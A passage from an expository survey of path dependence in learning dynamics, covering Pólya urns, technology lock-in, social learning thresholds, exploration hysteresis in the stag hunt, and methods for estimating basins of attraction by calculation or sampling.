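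Dividing both switching probabilities by a million leaves the chain ergodic and its long-run average at 5.5, but it lengthens a typical spell of hare hunting from 100 rounds to 100 million. Ergodicity describes behavior over an unlimited future, so a society can be ergodic even if nobody lives long enough to experience the average.

### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is the standard example of early chance with permanent effects. It starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this without end. The number of balls keeps growing, so the urn never returns to an earlier state and the test for closed classes doesn't apply. But we can still ask whether every run approaches the same share of red.

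An urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn is returned along with another of the same colour. The probability of a sequence of draws depends on how many reds it contains, but not on their order. For example, red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and red, blue, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Any sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of exactly k reds is 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n. As the draws continue, the share of red converges with probability 1, and its limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

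The average share across all runs is one half at every stage, but only 2% of runs settle within one percentage point of it. Reporting only the average would therefore describe very few runs accurately.

Early draws matter most. If the first draw is red, red ends up with more than half the urn in three runs out of four. Once the urn holds 100 balls, 70 of them red, red's final share has an expected value of 70% and a standard deviation of less than five percentage points.

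Learners can show this kind of path dependence for at least four reasons. Their steps may shrink until they stop moving, as in the urn. Chance may carry them into a state they cannot leave. Deterministic learning may have several basins of attraction. Noise that would eventually move them may be too weak to do so within any period of interest.

### Steps that shrink

When the urn holds N balls and the share of red is s, the next draw raises the share by (1 − s)/(N + 1) or lowers it by s/(N + 1). Many learning rules have this form. In fictitious play, for example, an agent's hundredth observation changes the frequencies it responds to by at most 1/100.

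Stochastic approximation is the theory of processes with shrinking steps. If the step in round k has size 1/k, the variance that noise can still add after round n is roughly proportional to 1/n, because the remaining terms 1/k² sum to about 1/n. The effect of noise therefore fades. But the sum of the steps is infinite, so a steady pull in one direction can still move the state any distance.

The Pólya urn has no such pull, because the expected change in s is zero, and it can come to rest anywhere. Suppose instead that someone looks at three random balls, returning each before taking the next, and adds one ball of the majority colour. The expected change is then s(1 − s)(2s − 1)/(N + 1), which pushes the share away from one half. Over long periods the share follows the differential equation

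s′ = s(1 − s)(2s − 1),

and it ends at 0 or 1. The equation determines the possible end states, and early chance selects one.

In 1999, Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch applied this method to fictitious play with small random disturbances to the payoffs. They proved that, under mild conditions, almost every run converges in games with two players and two actions each. They also found parameter values for Jordan's three-player game at which runs almost never converge.

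If steps shrink too fast, learning can stop short of any equilibrium. With steps of 1/k² in round k, all the movement after round 100 adds up to about 0.01. Agents who are still far from an equilibrium then will never reach it, even if they could gain by switching. With a constant step size, new accidents always count as much as old ones. Early accidents then have a permanent effect only if something else preserves it.

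### Technologies that lock in

History can decide where a society of learners ends up when there is a state that agents cannot leave. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, studied adopters who arrive one at a time and permanently choose technology A or B. Half naturally prefer A and half naturally prefer B, but the payoff to each technology also depends on how many people have already adopted it. An observer knows all the payoffs but not the order in which the two types arrive. Arthur calls this gap in the observer's knowledge "historical small events".

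Suppose adopters gain 4.5 from choosing the technology they naturally prefer, and each earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's payoff. As long as neither technology leads by more than four adopters, everyone follows their own preference, so A's lead rises or falls by one with equal odds. Once A leads by five, even those who prefer B do better with A, and everyone adopts A from then on. Likewise, everyone adopts B once it leads by five. A's lead is a random walk between two absorbing barriers. It reaches one of them after 25 adopters on average, and each technology wins half the time. If the first three adopters all prefer A, its chance of winning rises to 80%.

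Adoption can also lower the payoff, as with hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as good dam sites run out. If each adopter lowers a technology's payoff by 1, even those who prefer A choose B once A leads by five, and the lead falls again. The barriers now reflect the walk instead of absorbing it, so A's market share tends to one half in almost every run. The share also tends to one half when adoption has no effect on payoffs, because the lead, though unbounded, grows much more slowly than the number of adopters.

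Arthur adds that a market with increasing returns soon becomes hard to steer. In the numerical example, when A's lead reaches five, a subsidy of just over 0.5 is enough to keep people who prefer B adopting it. After another hundred adopters, the subsidy has to be more than 100.5.

Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur's work with drawing attention to how common positive feedbacks are in the economy. But in a 2006 article on path dependence, he warned against assuming that every influence of the past affects the final outcome. He calls a process outcome-dependent if the past affects what happens next, and equilibrium-dependent if it affects the long-run distribution of outcomes.

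Arthur's market with diminishing returns is only outcome-dependent. Each adopter's choice depends on earlier ones, but the market share goes to one half regardless. Page gives the example of an urn where each draw is followed by adding a ball of the opposite colour. Each draw changes the odds of the next, but a typical run still ends at an even split. Evidence that agents respond to their history therefore does not show that their long-run outcome depends on it.

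Page also asks whether the order of past events matters or only how often each occurred. Only the totals matter in the Pólya urn, but the order also matters for an agent that gives more weight to recent payoffs. If its estimate of an action's value starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new payoff, it ends at 0.25 after payoffs of 1 and then 0, and at 0.5 after the same payoffs in reverse. A model that kept only the totals would therefore omit part of the agent's state.

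### How much newcomers observe

Adopters in Arthur's model know every earlier choice, whereas newcomers in Heller and Mohlin's *Social Learning and the Shadow of the Past* (2018) see only a few. In each period, newcomers replace a share β of a very large population. Each newcomer observes the actions of a random number of people, possibly none, and then chooses an action to keep for life. Because the population is so large, chance averages out and the population's path is deterministic, so only the starting state can change where it ends up.

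If newcomers observe fewer than one action on average, the population converges to the same state from every start. This holds for any rule by which they turn observations into choices, and it doesn't matter what the payoffs are. To see why, compare two populations that start in different states. Newcomers in one can behave differently from newcomers in the other only if they see different samples. The distance between the two distributions of samples is at most μ times the distance between the populations, where μ is the average number of actions observed. After one period, the distance between the populations is therefore at most

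1 − β + βμ

times what it was. When μ is below 1, this factor is too, and the distance shrinks to nothing.

With μ above 1, some rule always allows more than one steady state, but some of these states may be unstable, meaning that the slightest disturbance moves the population away. The starting point has a lasting effect only if at least two states are stable. Heller and Mohlin show that when μ exceeds 2, some rule always allows at least two stable states. When μ is between 1 and 2, whether such a rule exists depends on how the observations are distributed. For instance, if there are two actions and nobody sees more than two people, at most one state is stable.

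In their main example, 99% of newcomers see one person and copy the technology that person uses. If the other 1% see nobody and choose at random, μ is 0.99 and the population always ends evenly divided. If they instead see three people and follow the majority, μ is 1.02 and whichever technology starts with a majority takes over completely.

These statements concern the very long run. Suppose each generation replaces the whole population. When the 1% choose at random, a technology that starts with 90% of users still has about 65% after a hundred generations. When the 1% follow a majority of three, a technology that starts with 51% needs about 1,100 generations to reach 99%. An observer could hardly tell the two societies apart for the first few dozen generations, although history decides the outcome only in the second.

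A second example shows how the higher threshold can affect welfare. People play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They see two of their opponent's past actions 95% of the time, copy whichever action was more common, and break ties by defecting 51% of the time. If they see one action the other 5% of the time, μ is 1.95 and any initial defection spreads to everyone. If they see three actions instead, μ is 2.05 and cooperation takes over whenever fewer than 31% defect at first.

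The theorem gives a condition under which history cannot matter. When newcomers observe more than this condition allows, it shows only that *some* rule would make history matter, and actual people or programs may not use such a rule. In a draft with the same title, Heller and Mohlin (2017) therefore also weight each observation by how much it can change behaviour. Newcomers who always see one person, but adopt technology A with probability 95% after seeing A and 5% after seeing B, have an effective sample of 0.9, so where their society ends up does not depend on where it started.

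### Ergodic in theory, stuck in practice

In a finite population, chance does not average out completely. According to the same draft, the start determines which of several stable states the population reaches in the medium run, and it probably stays there for a long time. But over an unlimited period, rare coincidences will now and then carry it from one to another, and the frequencies of those coincidences determine where it spends most of its time. Each stable state is then only metastable, like the hunters' spells of 100 million rounds. An experimenter who stops soon after a population of people or language models has settled on a convention cannot tell whether that state is metastable or permanent.

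The hunters' spells have the same average length however long the chain has been running, but in other systems spells grow longer with time. Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2024) found this in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*. Their model can be pictured as a large party in a house with two rooms. Every guest likes some of the others and dislikes the rest, to randomly varying degrees, and wants to share a room with the people they like and avoid the others. After each round, guests update a running estimate of which room suits them better and usually go there next.

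When feelings are mostly mutual and guests have long memories, the party settles into an arrangement that is not the best possible. With fully mutual feelings and no noise, the average reward is about 1.40, extrapolated to a very large party. This is below the 1.53 of the best possible arrangement but well above the 1.01 or so of a typical arrangement in which no guest wants to move. To find the best arrangement, a central planner would need computing time that grows exponentially with the number of guests.

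The starting point has very little effect on how well the group does as a whole, but a very large effect on which members do well. In a large party with fixed likes and dislikes, knowing which guests fare best from one starting arrangement barely helps predict which will fare best from another. A small random change to the likes and dislikes should also change who fares best.

If guests sometimes choose the worse room, no arrangement is permanent. The party stays close to one arrangement for a long time, then moves to another that does not resemble it. These stays grow longer as the party goes on, which physicists call ageing. The guests' memory parameter is fixed, so shrinking steps do not cause the ageing. A modest amount of this noise also raises the average reward, because it lets the party leave arrangements that are easy to reach but not very good.

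Ageing makes it risky to extrapolate from early observations. Someone who saw the first few arrangements break up quickly might expect the next to do the same, and someone who arrived late might mistake a temporary arrangement for a permanent one. The evidence comes from simulations and the physics of disordered magnets, and it applies to a model in which each agent has a random effect on every other. Garnier-Brun and colleagues expect similar results on sparser networks, which would be more realistic for an economy, but did not test this.

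### Raising exploration and lowering it again

The parameters of learning can change over time. Engineers often make learning programs try many actions early in training and fewer later. A system shows hysteresis if a temporary change in these parameters has a permanent effect.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied this in a smooth version of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value and favours actions with higher estimates. Its equation is the replicator equation with the forgetting term described earlier, and the exploration rate δ is α/β, the ratio of forgetting to payoff response.

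In the stag hunt, two hunters who behave alike are at rest when their probability x of hunting stag satisfies

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (3x − 2)/δ.

For low δ this has stable solutions near 0 and 1 and an unstable one in between. As δ rises, the solution near 1 and the unstable one move towards each other, then meet and disappear at δ ≈ 0.32. The table shows a pair that starts by hunting stag and stays at each exploration rate long enough to settle.

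| Exploration rate, in order | Probability of stag | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99% | 9.9 |
| 0.30 | 94% | 9.3 |
| 0.35 | 0.3% | 4.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 0.20 | Below 0.01% | 4.0 |

The exploration rate ends where it began, but welfare has fallen by more than half. So two pairs with the same rules and exploration rate can behave in opposite ways because of something that happened to one of them long ago. But the hunters recover if exploration returns to 0.20 before their probability of choosing stag drops below about 0.73.

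Exploring even more would not bring the hunters back. At any x between 1/2 and 2/3, hare has a higher payoff than stag, and random choice pulls x down towards 1/2, so no exploration rate can hold the hunters there. The solutions near stag are therefore not connected to the others. Leonardos and Piliouras prove a general version of this for two-action coordination games in which both agents prefer the same equilibrium. In these games, if even one agent explores enough, both end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium after exploration stops, wherever they started.

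A burst of exploration can help or harm the learners, depending on the game. If both agents prefer the risk-dominant equilibrium, the burst helps by moving pairs that started in the other basin to that equilibrium. Leonardos and Piliouras construct games in which exploration multiplies every agent's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor, and others in which it divides payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor. In a simulated game with ten actions per agent, they started learners near each of the 100 pure profiles. The learners first settled at different local optima, then became nearly random as exploration peaked, and finally all converged to the same profile regardless of where they had started. In that game, it was the best profile.

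The outcome is harder to predict if the two agents prefer different equilibria, as they do in the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game. In this game the solutions form one connected surface, and the agents may or may not return to where they were. Changing one agent's exploration schedule while keeping the other's fixed was enough to change the final equilibrium.

### Is lock-in a loss?

Arthur (1989) concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that an economy can become locked in to a technology that is "not necessarily efficient". Many readers took the stronger view that lock-in is generally inefficient, which the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed in a series of articles in the 1990s.

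Liebowitz and Margolis separated three situations. In the first, history decides the outcome but no alternative is better, as with the side of the road on which people drive. In the second, people later regret the outcome but could not have known better at the time. In the third, people failed to bring about a better outcome that was known and achievable. They argued that only the third situation, which is remediable, is a market failure, and that convincing examples are rare. A critical account on FindLaw similarly reserves "lock-in" for cases where people know of superior alternatives and could switch without high costs.

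Arthur's market with two types of adopter can be harmless in this sense. In the numerical version above, total welfare is the same whether A or B wins, because the two outcomes are mirror images. A loss can arise if the technologies improve at different rates. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, A gives a payoff of 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, and B gives 8 plus 3 for each earlier adopter. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and nobody ever tries B. Ten adopters receive 145 in total, but they would have received 215 if they had all chosen B.

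A payment of slightly more than 2 to the first adopter would have prevented this, since the second would then have earned 11 from B and 10 from A. Liebowitz and Margolis stress that someone often has a reason to make such a payment. An owner of technology B could cover the first adopter's loss and recover the money from later adopters. Nobody can do this in Arthur's model, because he assumes that both technologies are free for all to use and that nobody can set their prices. Some of the inefficiency therefore comes from that assumption.

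Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David had described in 1985 as an inferior standard that survived by accident. They found that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout came largely from weak tests, some of which involved August Dvorak. If they are right, the keyboard is still an example of path dependence, but it has not been shown to have left typists worse off.

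David replied that path dependence describes how a process unfolds and does not imply inefficiency, so a lack of proven market failures is no argument against it. Timing is also a problem, because the owner of B can profit from an early payment only by knowing, before anyone has used either technology, which will improve faster. Once ten people have adopted A, it takes subsidies of about 30 in total to move newcomers to B for good, and after a hundred it takes about 1,785, so the remedy costs least when there is the least evidence for it. Foresight does not necessarily help either, as Arthur found that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in more likely.

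The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, where a gauge is worth more to a railway the more connecting lines use it. A railway that changes alone loses its connections, even if all the railways would gain by changing together. Whether such a loss is remediable depends on whether the parties can negotiate, as it does for the hunters who ended up with hares after a burst of exploration. Two people could fix that in a short conversation. Learning programs that see only their own payoffs cannot propose a joint change, so their loss could last indefinitely without being remediable.

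At the party with two rooms, the reward falls about 8% short of the best possible, but nobody can identify the better arrangement in a reasonable time, so the loss is not a failure by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard. Their test is good for deciding whether to blame a market or its participants, but it leaves out losses that a designer might still prevent by choosing a different starting point or learning rule.

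## How can the probability of each attractor be worked out?

When learning is deterministic and the prior is uniform, the probability of an attractor is its basin's share of the strategy space, which is an area for two hunters and a volume in larger games. Researchers can calculate this share exactly in a few small games. In the rest, they replace the dynamics with a simpler process, or run many simulations and count how many end at each attractor.

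### The area of a basin

Panageas and Piliouras calculated the hare basin of the stag hunt exactly. Its border passes through the mixed equilibrium, where both hunters choose stag with probability 2/3. (One sentence in their paper assigns this probability to hare, but the payoffs and the proof assign it to stag.)

The calculation needs a quantity that stays constant along each trajectory. Dividing the replicator equation for y by the one for x removes time:

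dy/dx = y(1 − y)(3x − 2) / [x(1 − x)(3y − 2)].

Collecting the terms in y on the left and those in x on the right gives

(3y − 2) / [y(1 − y)] dy = (3x − 2) / [x(1 − x)] dx.

The fraction on the right equals 1/(1 − x) − 2/x, and its integral is −ln[x²(1 − x)]. The left side integrates the same way, so the ratio of x²(1 − x) to y²(1 − y) stays constant as the hunters learn.

Trajectories on the border between the basins end at the mixed equilibrium, where x = y and the ratio is 1. Every point on the border therefore satisfies x²(1 − x) = y²(1 − y), which one can rearrange as

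(x − y)(x + y − x² − xy − y²) = 0.

The first factor is zero on the diagonal, along which two identical hunters move away from the mixed equilibrium. The second gives the border itself:

x + y = x² + xy + y².

This is an arc of an ellipse that runs from (0, 1) through (2/3, 2/3) to (1, 0). Solving for y gives

y = ½[1 − x + √(1 + 2x − 3x²)],

and hare-hare attracts every start below that curve. To find the area, integrate from x = 0 to x = 1. The term ½(1 − x) contributes 1/4. The square root traces a stretched arc of a circle, and half of it contributes 1/12 + 2√3π/27. The total is

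(9 + 2√3π)/27 ≈ 0.736.

Straight lines give bounds on the hare basin's area without any integration. The border bulges towards stag-stag, so the two chords joining (2/3, 2/3) to the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) lie inside the hare basin. The area below them is 2/3. The tangent x + y = 4/3 lies on the stag side of the border, and the area below it is 7/9, so the hare share must be between 0.667 and 0.778.

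Panageas and Piliouras use polygons of this kind for coordination games in which matching on one action has a payoff w times that of matching on the other. Their bounds imply that the better action's basin covers between w/(w + 1) and 1 − 2/(w + 1)² of the square. They then define the average price of anarchy, which weights each equilibrium's welfare by the size of its basin. For a star network, in which one central agent plays the game with each of n others, they find n conserved quantities, which are enough to determine where any starting point leads without simulating the path.

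### One game, several answers

The figure of 0.736 describes two hunters who learn separately, at the same speed, by the replicator equation. Each of these assumptions affects it.

If a single population learns one shared strategy, a starting point drawn uniformly at random leads to hare with probability 2/3, as with the two hunters from the same village. The probability is also 2/3 for two separate hunters if one learns far faster than the other. The fast learner settles on its best reply before the slow learner's strategy has changed much, so the outcome depends only on whether the slow learner's initial probability of hunting stag was above 2/3.

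Under best-response dynamics, each hunter's probability moves towards the action that is currently better, at a speed proportional to the distance left. Suppose x starts above 2/3 and y below it. Then x falls while y rises, and the pair ends at stag-stag if y crosses 2/3 first, which happens when the starting values satisfy x + 2y > 2. Over the whole square, exactly 1/6 of starting points lead to stag-stag and 5/6 to hare-hare. The start at (0.9, 0.5) leads to hare-hare here, but to stag-stag under the replicator equation.

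One can also ignore mixed strategies and follow a random walk between pure profiles. One agent switches at a time, and the probability of each switch is proportional to the agent's gain from it. When one hunter goes for the stag and the other for a hare, the stag hunter would gain 2 by switching and the hare hunter would gain 1, so the walk moves to hare-hare with probability 2/3. If the four profiles are equally likely starting points, the walk ends at hare-hare with probability (1 + 0 + 2/3 + 2/3)/4, or 7/12.

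| Model | Starting state | Probability of hare |
|---|---|---|
| Two hunters, best-response dynamics | Uniform over the square | 5/6 ≈ 0.833 |
| Two hunters, replicator dynamics | Uniform over the square | 0.736 |
| One population, replicator dynamics | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| Random walk on pure profiles | Uniform over four profiles | 7/12 ≈ 0.583 |

All four models make hare the likelier result, but the chance of the good outcome ranges from 17% to 42%.

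*Basins of Attraction* constructs symmetric three-action games in which almost no starting point leads to the same equilibrium under both best-response learning and replicator dynamics. The games contain misleading actions, which look attractive for a while and let small differences between the rules accumulate. An erratum to the published version (Golman and Page, 2009, *Basins of attraction and equilibrium selection under different learning rules*) corrects two of the theorems, which hold only for equilibria that uniformly resist small invasions as the payoffs approach their limit, not for every strict equilibrium.

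One learning rule can also favour a particular equilibrium more than another rule does across a range of games. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* finds that, in a class of generalised stag hunts, cultural learning reaches the cooperative equilibrium more often than learning in which individuals form beliefs on their own. The table shows the same pattern if one reads the replicator equation as a model of people who copy those doing better. According to *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, even a small presence of a second learning rule changes which equilibrium the population finds in some coordination games. An analyst who knows the payoffs exactly but the learning rule only roughly may therefore get the probabilities badly wrong.

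### Proving where a start will end

*Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2015) used a conserved quantity to describe the basins of two-action coordination games in general. Larger games rarely have such a convenient conserved quantity. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) recovers part of the method for any two-player game with a strict pure equilibrium, in which either player would do worse by switching actions alone.

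Hirota takes that equilibrium as the target and defines each player's lead as the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the target action and that of the player's most probable other action. The growth rate of one player's lead depends on all of the other player's action probabilities, but the payoffs guarantee a minimum rate that depends only on the other player's lead. If both leads grew at exactly these minimum rates, they would form a two-variable system with a conserved quantity, as in the stag hunt. Any starting point on the target's side of that system's border must also converge to the target in the full game.

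In this test, one player's large lead can make up for the other's deficit. One of Hirota's examples adds a coordination action to rock-paper-scissors. The row player initially plays this action with probability 10%, and the column player with probability 96%. The column player's probability falls at first because the action is initially that player's worst, but the test proves that both players end up coordinating.

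For each number of actions from two to six, Hirota generated 100 random games and drew 2,000 starts uniformly at random in each. With two actions, the test identified the target's entire basin. With three, it covered 48% of all starts, while at least 83% converged to the target in simulation. The corresponding figures were 7% and 68% with four actions, and 0.1% and 57% with six. Trying 16 variants of the test on each start raised coverage to 55% with three actions, 14% with four and 0.7% with six. With more than three actions, such proofs cover too little of the basin to estimate its size.

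### Walking between pure profiles

Hakim and colleagues avoid this difficulty by following only the moves between pure profiles. Their process, the Conley-Markov chain, extends the random walk in the last row of the table to any finite game. From each profile, it follows an arrow of the preference graph with probability proportional to the switching agent's gain. The end states are the sink equilibria.

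The algorithm first merges every sink equilibrium into a single node that the walk never leaves. It then finds the hitting probability of each sink S from each profile i, which is the probability that a walk from i ends in S. Writing pᵢⱼ for the probability of a step from i to j, the hitting probabilities satisfy

hᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ hⱼ,

with h equal to 1 at S and 0 at the other sinks. In the stag hunt, the equation for a mismatched profile is h = (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0). Given a prior over pure profiles, the weighted average of these numbers is the outcome distribution.

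Ties complicate the calculation. When an agent is indifferent between two actions, its probabilities drift like a balanced random walk. With steps of size σ, crossing from one action to the other takes on the order of 1/σ² steps. Hakim and colleagues therefore give each tied switch a probability proportional to ε and study the limit as ε goes to zero.

Deleting the ties would give wrong answers. Suppose a hare is worth 5, instead of 4, to a hunter whose partner goes for the stag. Stag-stag is still a Nash equilibrium, but each hunter is now indifferent about leaving it. Once one of them switches to hare, the other gains 2 by doing the same, and the pair then stays at hare-hare. Without the ties, the walk would stay at stag-stag whenever it started there, so hare-hare would have a probability of 3/4 from a uniform start instead of 1. The replicator equation also leads to hare-hare, since hare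 then earns more than stag against any partner who sometimes hunts hare.

Choosing a tiny ε and solving the equations numerically is unreliable because rounding errors swamp such small numbers, and solving them with ε as a symbol takes too long in a large game. Hakim and colleagues instead look for "pseudosinks", groups of profiles that the walk can leave only through tied switches. The walk stays in a pseudosink for so long that where it entered no longer affects where it leaves. The probability that it leaves through a given exit is proportional to the time it spends at the profile next to that exit multiplied by the weight of the tie.

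For example, a pseudosink might be the four-profile loop of matching pennies, where the walk spends a quarter of its time at each profile. If one profile has a tied switch to sink A, two others each have one to sink B, and all three switches have equal weight, the walk ends in A with probability 1/3 and in B with probability 2/3, wherever in the loop it starts. The algorithm replaces the loop with a single node that has ordinary arrows to A and B with those probabilities. This may create new pseudosinks, so the algorithm searches again. Each round reduces the largest number of ties that any profile needs to reach a sink. Once every profile can reach a sink without ties, the algorithm deletes the remaining ties and solves ordinary equations for the probabilities.

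The theorem gives a running time of order |E|^(4/3), where |E| is the number of arrows, and the more detailed analysis shows that the slowest steps take almost linear time. This is fast relative to the size of the payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players. For games described compactly, such as those on a network, even finding the sink equilibria is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general method is very unlikely.

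Hakim and colleagues present the chain as the limit of a noisy form of replicator dynamics, as the noise goes to zero and the agents' starting point approaches a pure profile. Under the replicator equation without noise, if starting points are drawn uniformly with both hunters within 0.01 of a mismatched corner, only about one in 300 leads to stag-stag, whereas the chain gives that outcome a probability of one in three. The deviation that gains 2 grows like e²ᵗ and the one that gains 1 only like eᵗ, so the first nearly always takes over. The chain's probabilities therefore depend on how noise acts at the start.

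The algorithm's end states are also an approximation, because it uses sink equilibria to represent attractors. *Preference graphs* (2025) argues that sink equilibria predict the long-run behaviour of the replicator better than Nash equilibria do, but in the counterexamples of Biggar and Papadimitriou, one attractor contains two sink equilibria. In such a game, the algorithm splits the attractor's probability between them.

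Hakim and colleagues use simulations for priors that include mixed strategies. In each step of their noisy dynamics, every agent moves slightly towards its best response and receives a small random push. Once an action's probability reaches zero, it stays at zero. They generated random games with between 2 and 12 players and between 2 and 12 actions each, although a game with 12 of both would have about nine trillion action profiles, far too many for the laptop they used. They drew starting points, usually from a uniform prior, and ran the dynamics several times from each, 40 times in one example.

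They judged an estimate good enough when the running distribution came within 1% of the final one in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. This shows that further runs had stopped changing the estimate much, but it does not give a margin of error around the true distribution, because it compares the estimate only with its own later value.

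### Drawing starts and seeds

Simulation is often the only practical method when the agents are complicated programs. The procedure, which physicists call basin stability estimation, is to draw starting states from the prior, run the system from each, and record which attractor it reaches. The share of runs that reach an attractor is the estimate of its probability.

Random draws are more practical than a regular grid when there are many variables. With ten values for each variable, a grid takes 100 runs for two hunters (two variables) and a million for six variables. With random draws, the standard error of a share p estimated from N independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/N), however many variables there are. For a share of 0.736, a thousand runs give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. *Bayesian Basin Tracking* (Haerter, Wagemakers and colleagues, 2026) applied random sampling to a network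 of 100 coupled oscillators with 300 variables, for which no grid would be feasible.

For learners that act at random, the result of a run also depends on its seed, the number from which a computer generates all later chance events. Runs that share a starting state are not independent evidence about the prior as a whole. In the random walk on the stag hunt's four profiles, a thousand runs, each from a newly drawn profile, estimate the probability of 7/12 with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The same number of runs from only 25 drawn profiles, with 40 seeds each, gives a standard error of 7.3 points.

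Experimenters still have to run several seeds from each start to separate the effect of the start from the effect of later chance. In this example, differences between starts account for 54% of the variance in outcomes and chance for the other 46%. An experimenter who changed both the start and the seed on every run could not separate the two effects, and one who always used the same start would learn the odds only for that start.

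### Deciding where a run has ended

When stopping a run, the experimenter must judge whether it has settled. In the stag hunt, it is safe to stop once both probabilities are above 2/3, because they can then only rise. Hirota calculates a similar region around any strict pure equilibrium and stops a simulation as soon as it enters one. The two-variable test usually gives the same guarantee sooner. With four to six actions, the median run took about 70% as long to pass the test as to enter the region, and about 40% as long when passing any of the 16 variants was enough.

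Many runs never reach such a region. In Hirota's experiments, every run with two actions had been classified by the cutoff, time 1,000, but 30% of those with six actions had not. These unresolved runs may have been cycling or converging very slowly. Since 57% of the six-action starts had reached the target, the target's true share could be anywhere from 57% to 87%. Discarding the unresolved runs would give about 82%, but this assumes that they would divide in the same proportions as the rest. Some runs do converge slowly. With three actions, the test proved that 784 of the 200,000 starts would reach the target, although their simulations had not reached it by the cutoff.

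A run that has stayed in the same state for a while may still change later, so a lack of recent change is not a safe reason to stop it. In Shapley's loop, for example, each stay is longer than the last. When the payoffs are unknown, experimenters can continue a random subset of runs for ten times as long and report how many of their attractor labels change.

The experimenter must then decide which runs ended in the same attractor. Someone who labelled the runs of Shapley's game by their final profile would report six attractors instead of one. Comparing longer stretches of behaviour avoids this error but takes more computation, because 10,000 runs form about 50 million pairs to compare. Haerter and colleagues used a single score of how closely their oscillators moved together, and counted anything above 0.9 as synchronised. A threshold like this is fast, but it can merge outcomes that differ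 in ways the score does not measure, such as who benefits.

More runs do not correct errors in the simulation itself. Haerter and colleagues found that a larger share of starting states led to synchronisation than an earlier study of the same kind of network had reported. They had chosen their numerical method because other standard methods showed signs of instability, and the earlier study did not fully describe the method it used.

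*Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, 2016) finds that sampling starting states still gives a meaningful estimate of each basin's share when the border between basins is fractal. Sampling can fail for riddled basins, where starts that lead elsewhere lie arbitrarily close to every start in the basin, so any rounding of a starting state can change which attractor it reaches.

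### How much a few runs can reveal

*Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch* (2016) presents the sampling procedure as a way to find both the number of stable solutions and their basins. Sampling can miss attractors, so the number it finds is only a minimum. An attractor with a weight of 10% has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of not appearing in ten independent runs. If an attractor does not appear in ten runs, the 95% upper limit on its weight is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A 95% chance of seeing an attractor takes 29 runs if its weight is 10%, and 299 if its weight is 1%. Not seeing a rare but disastrous outcome in ten runs is therefore very little reassurance that it cannot happen.

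The usual formula for the standard error fails when none or all of the runs reach an attractor, because it gives an error of zero. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016), which ran 200 simulations for each of 5,000 network nodes, corrects this by adding one imaginary run that counts as half a success and half a failure. An attractor reached in none of ten runs then gets an estimated share of 0.5/11, or 4.5%, with an error above zero.

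Haerter and colleagues give a bound for all the shares at once. If a system has K end states, the probability that the absolute errors in their shares add up to ε or more is at most

2ᴷ exp(−Nε²/2).

With three end states, about 1,000 runs are enough to keep the total error in the estimated probabilities below 0.1 with 95% confidence. Each additional end state requires about 140 more runs. This bound is conservative, so fewer runs may be enough, but the number of end states must include any that nobody has seen yet.

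Their method reduces the number of simulations needed to repeat the estimate as a parameter changes. It begins with half an imaginary run for each end state and adds the observed counts. At the next parameter value, it keeps a discounted version of the old counts and adds a few new runs. If the new results fit a fresh start better than they fit the old counts, it discards the old counts and runs many new simulations. On the oscillator network, the method used less than a fifth of the simulations that full sampling would need, and its estimates typically differed from the fully sampled ones by about four percentage points.

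Haerter and colleagues did not test the method on learning agents. An obvious use would be to trace how the outcome distribution changes with the exploration rate. In the stag hunt, the stag attractor disappears when that rate reaches about 0.32, and the method would then have to detect that its old counts no longer apply.

### Which starting states?

All these methods take the prior as given. It is usually uniform, but what counts as uniform depends on how one describes the agents. Suppose the hunters keep value estimates, and the observer spreads the prior evenly over the log-odds of hunting stag, ln(x/(1 − x)), instead of over x. If the range of log-odds is very wide, nearly every start lies close to a corner of the square, and the probability of hare under the replicator equation tends to 5/8 instead of 0.736. If the range is narrow, both hunters start near one half and always end up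 hunting hare.

The number of actions also affects what a uniform prior implies. With n actions, the probability that a uniformly drawn mixed strategy puts more than half its weight on any single action is n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 75% for three actions and 2% for ten. Under a uniform prior, therefore, almost no agent in a game with many actions starts by playing one action more than half the time.

Adding agents has a similar effect. Suppose a thousand hunters draw their starting probabilities independently and uniformly, and each then meets the others at random. Their average will almost certainly be within 0.02 of one half, well below 2/3, so they all end up hunting hares. A single population with one shared strategy had a one-in-three chance of avoiding this, under a prior that also seemed uniform.

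Panageas and Piliouras treat the prior as a parameter, and their method works for any prior, including one in which the agents' starting beliefs are correlated. The method therefore doesn't rely on an arbitrary prior, but anyone who wants a single probability for each attractor still has to choose one.

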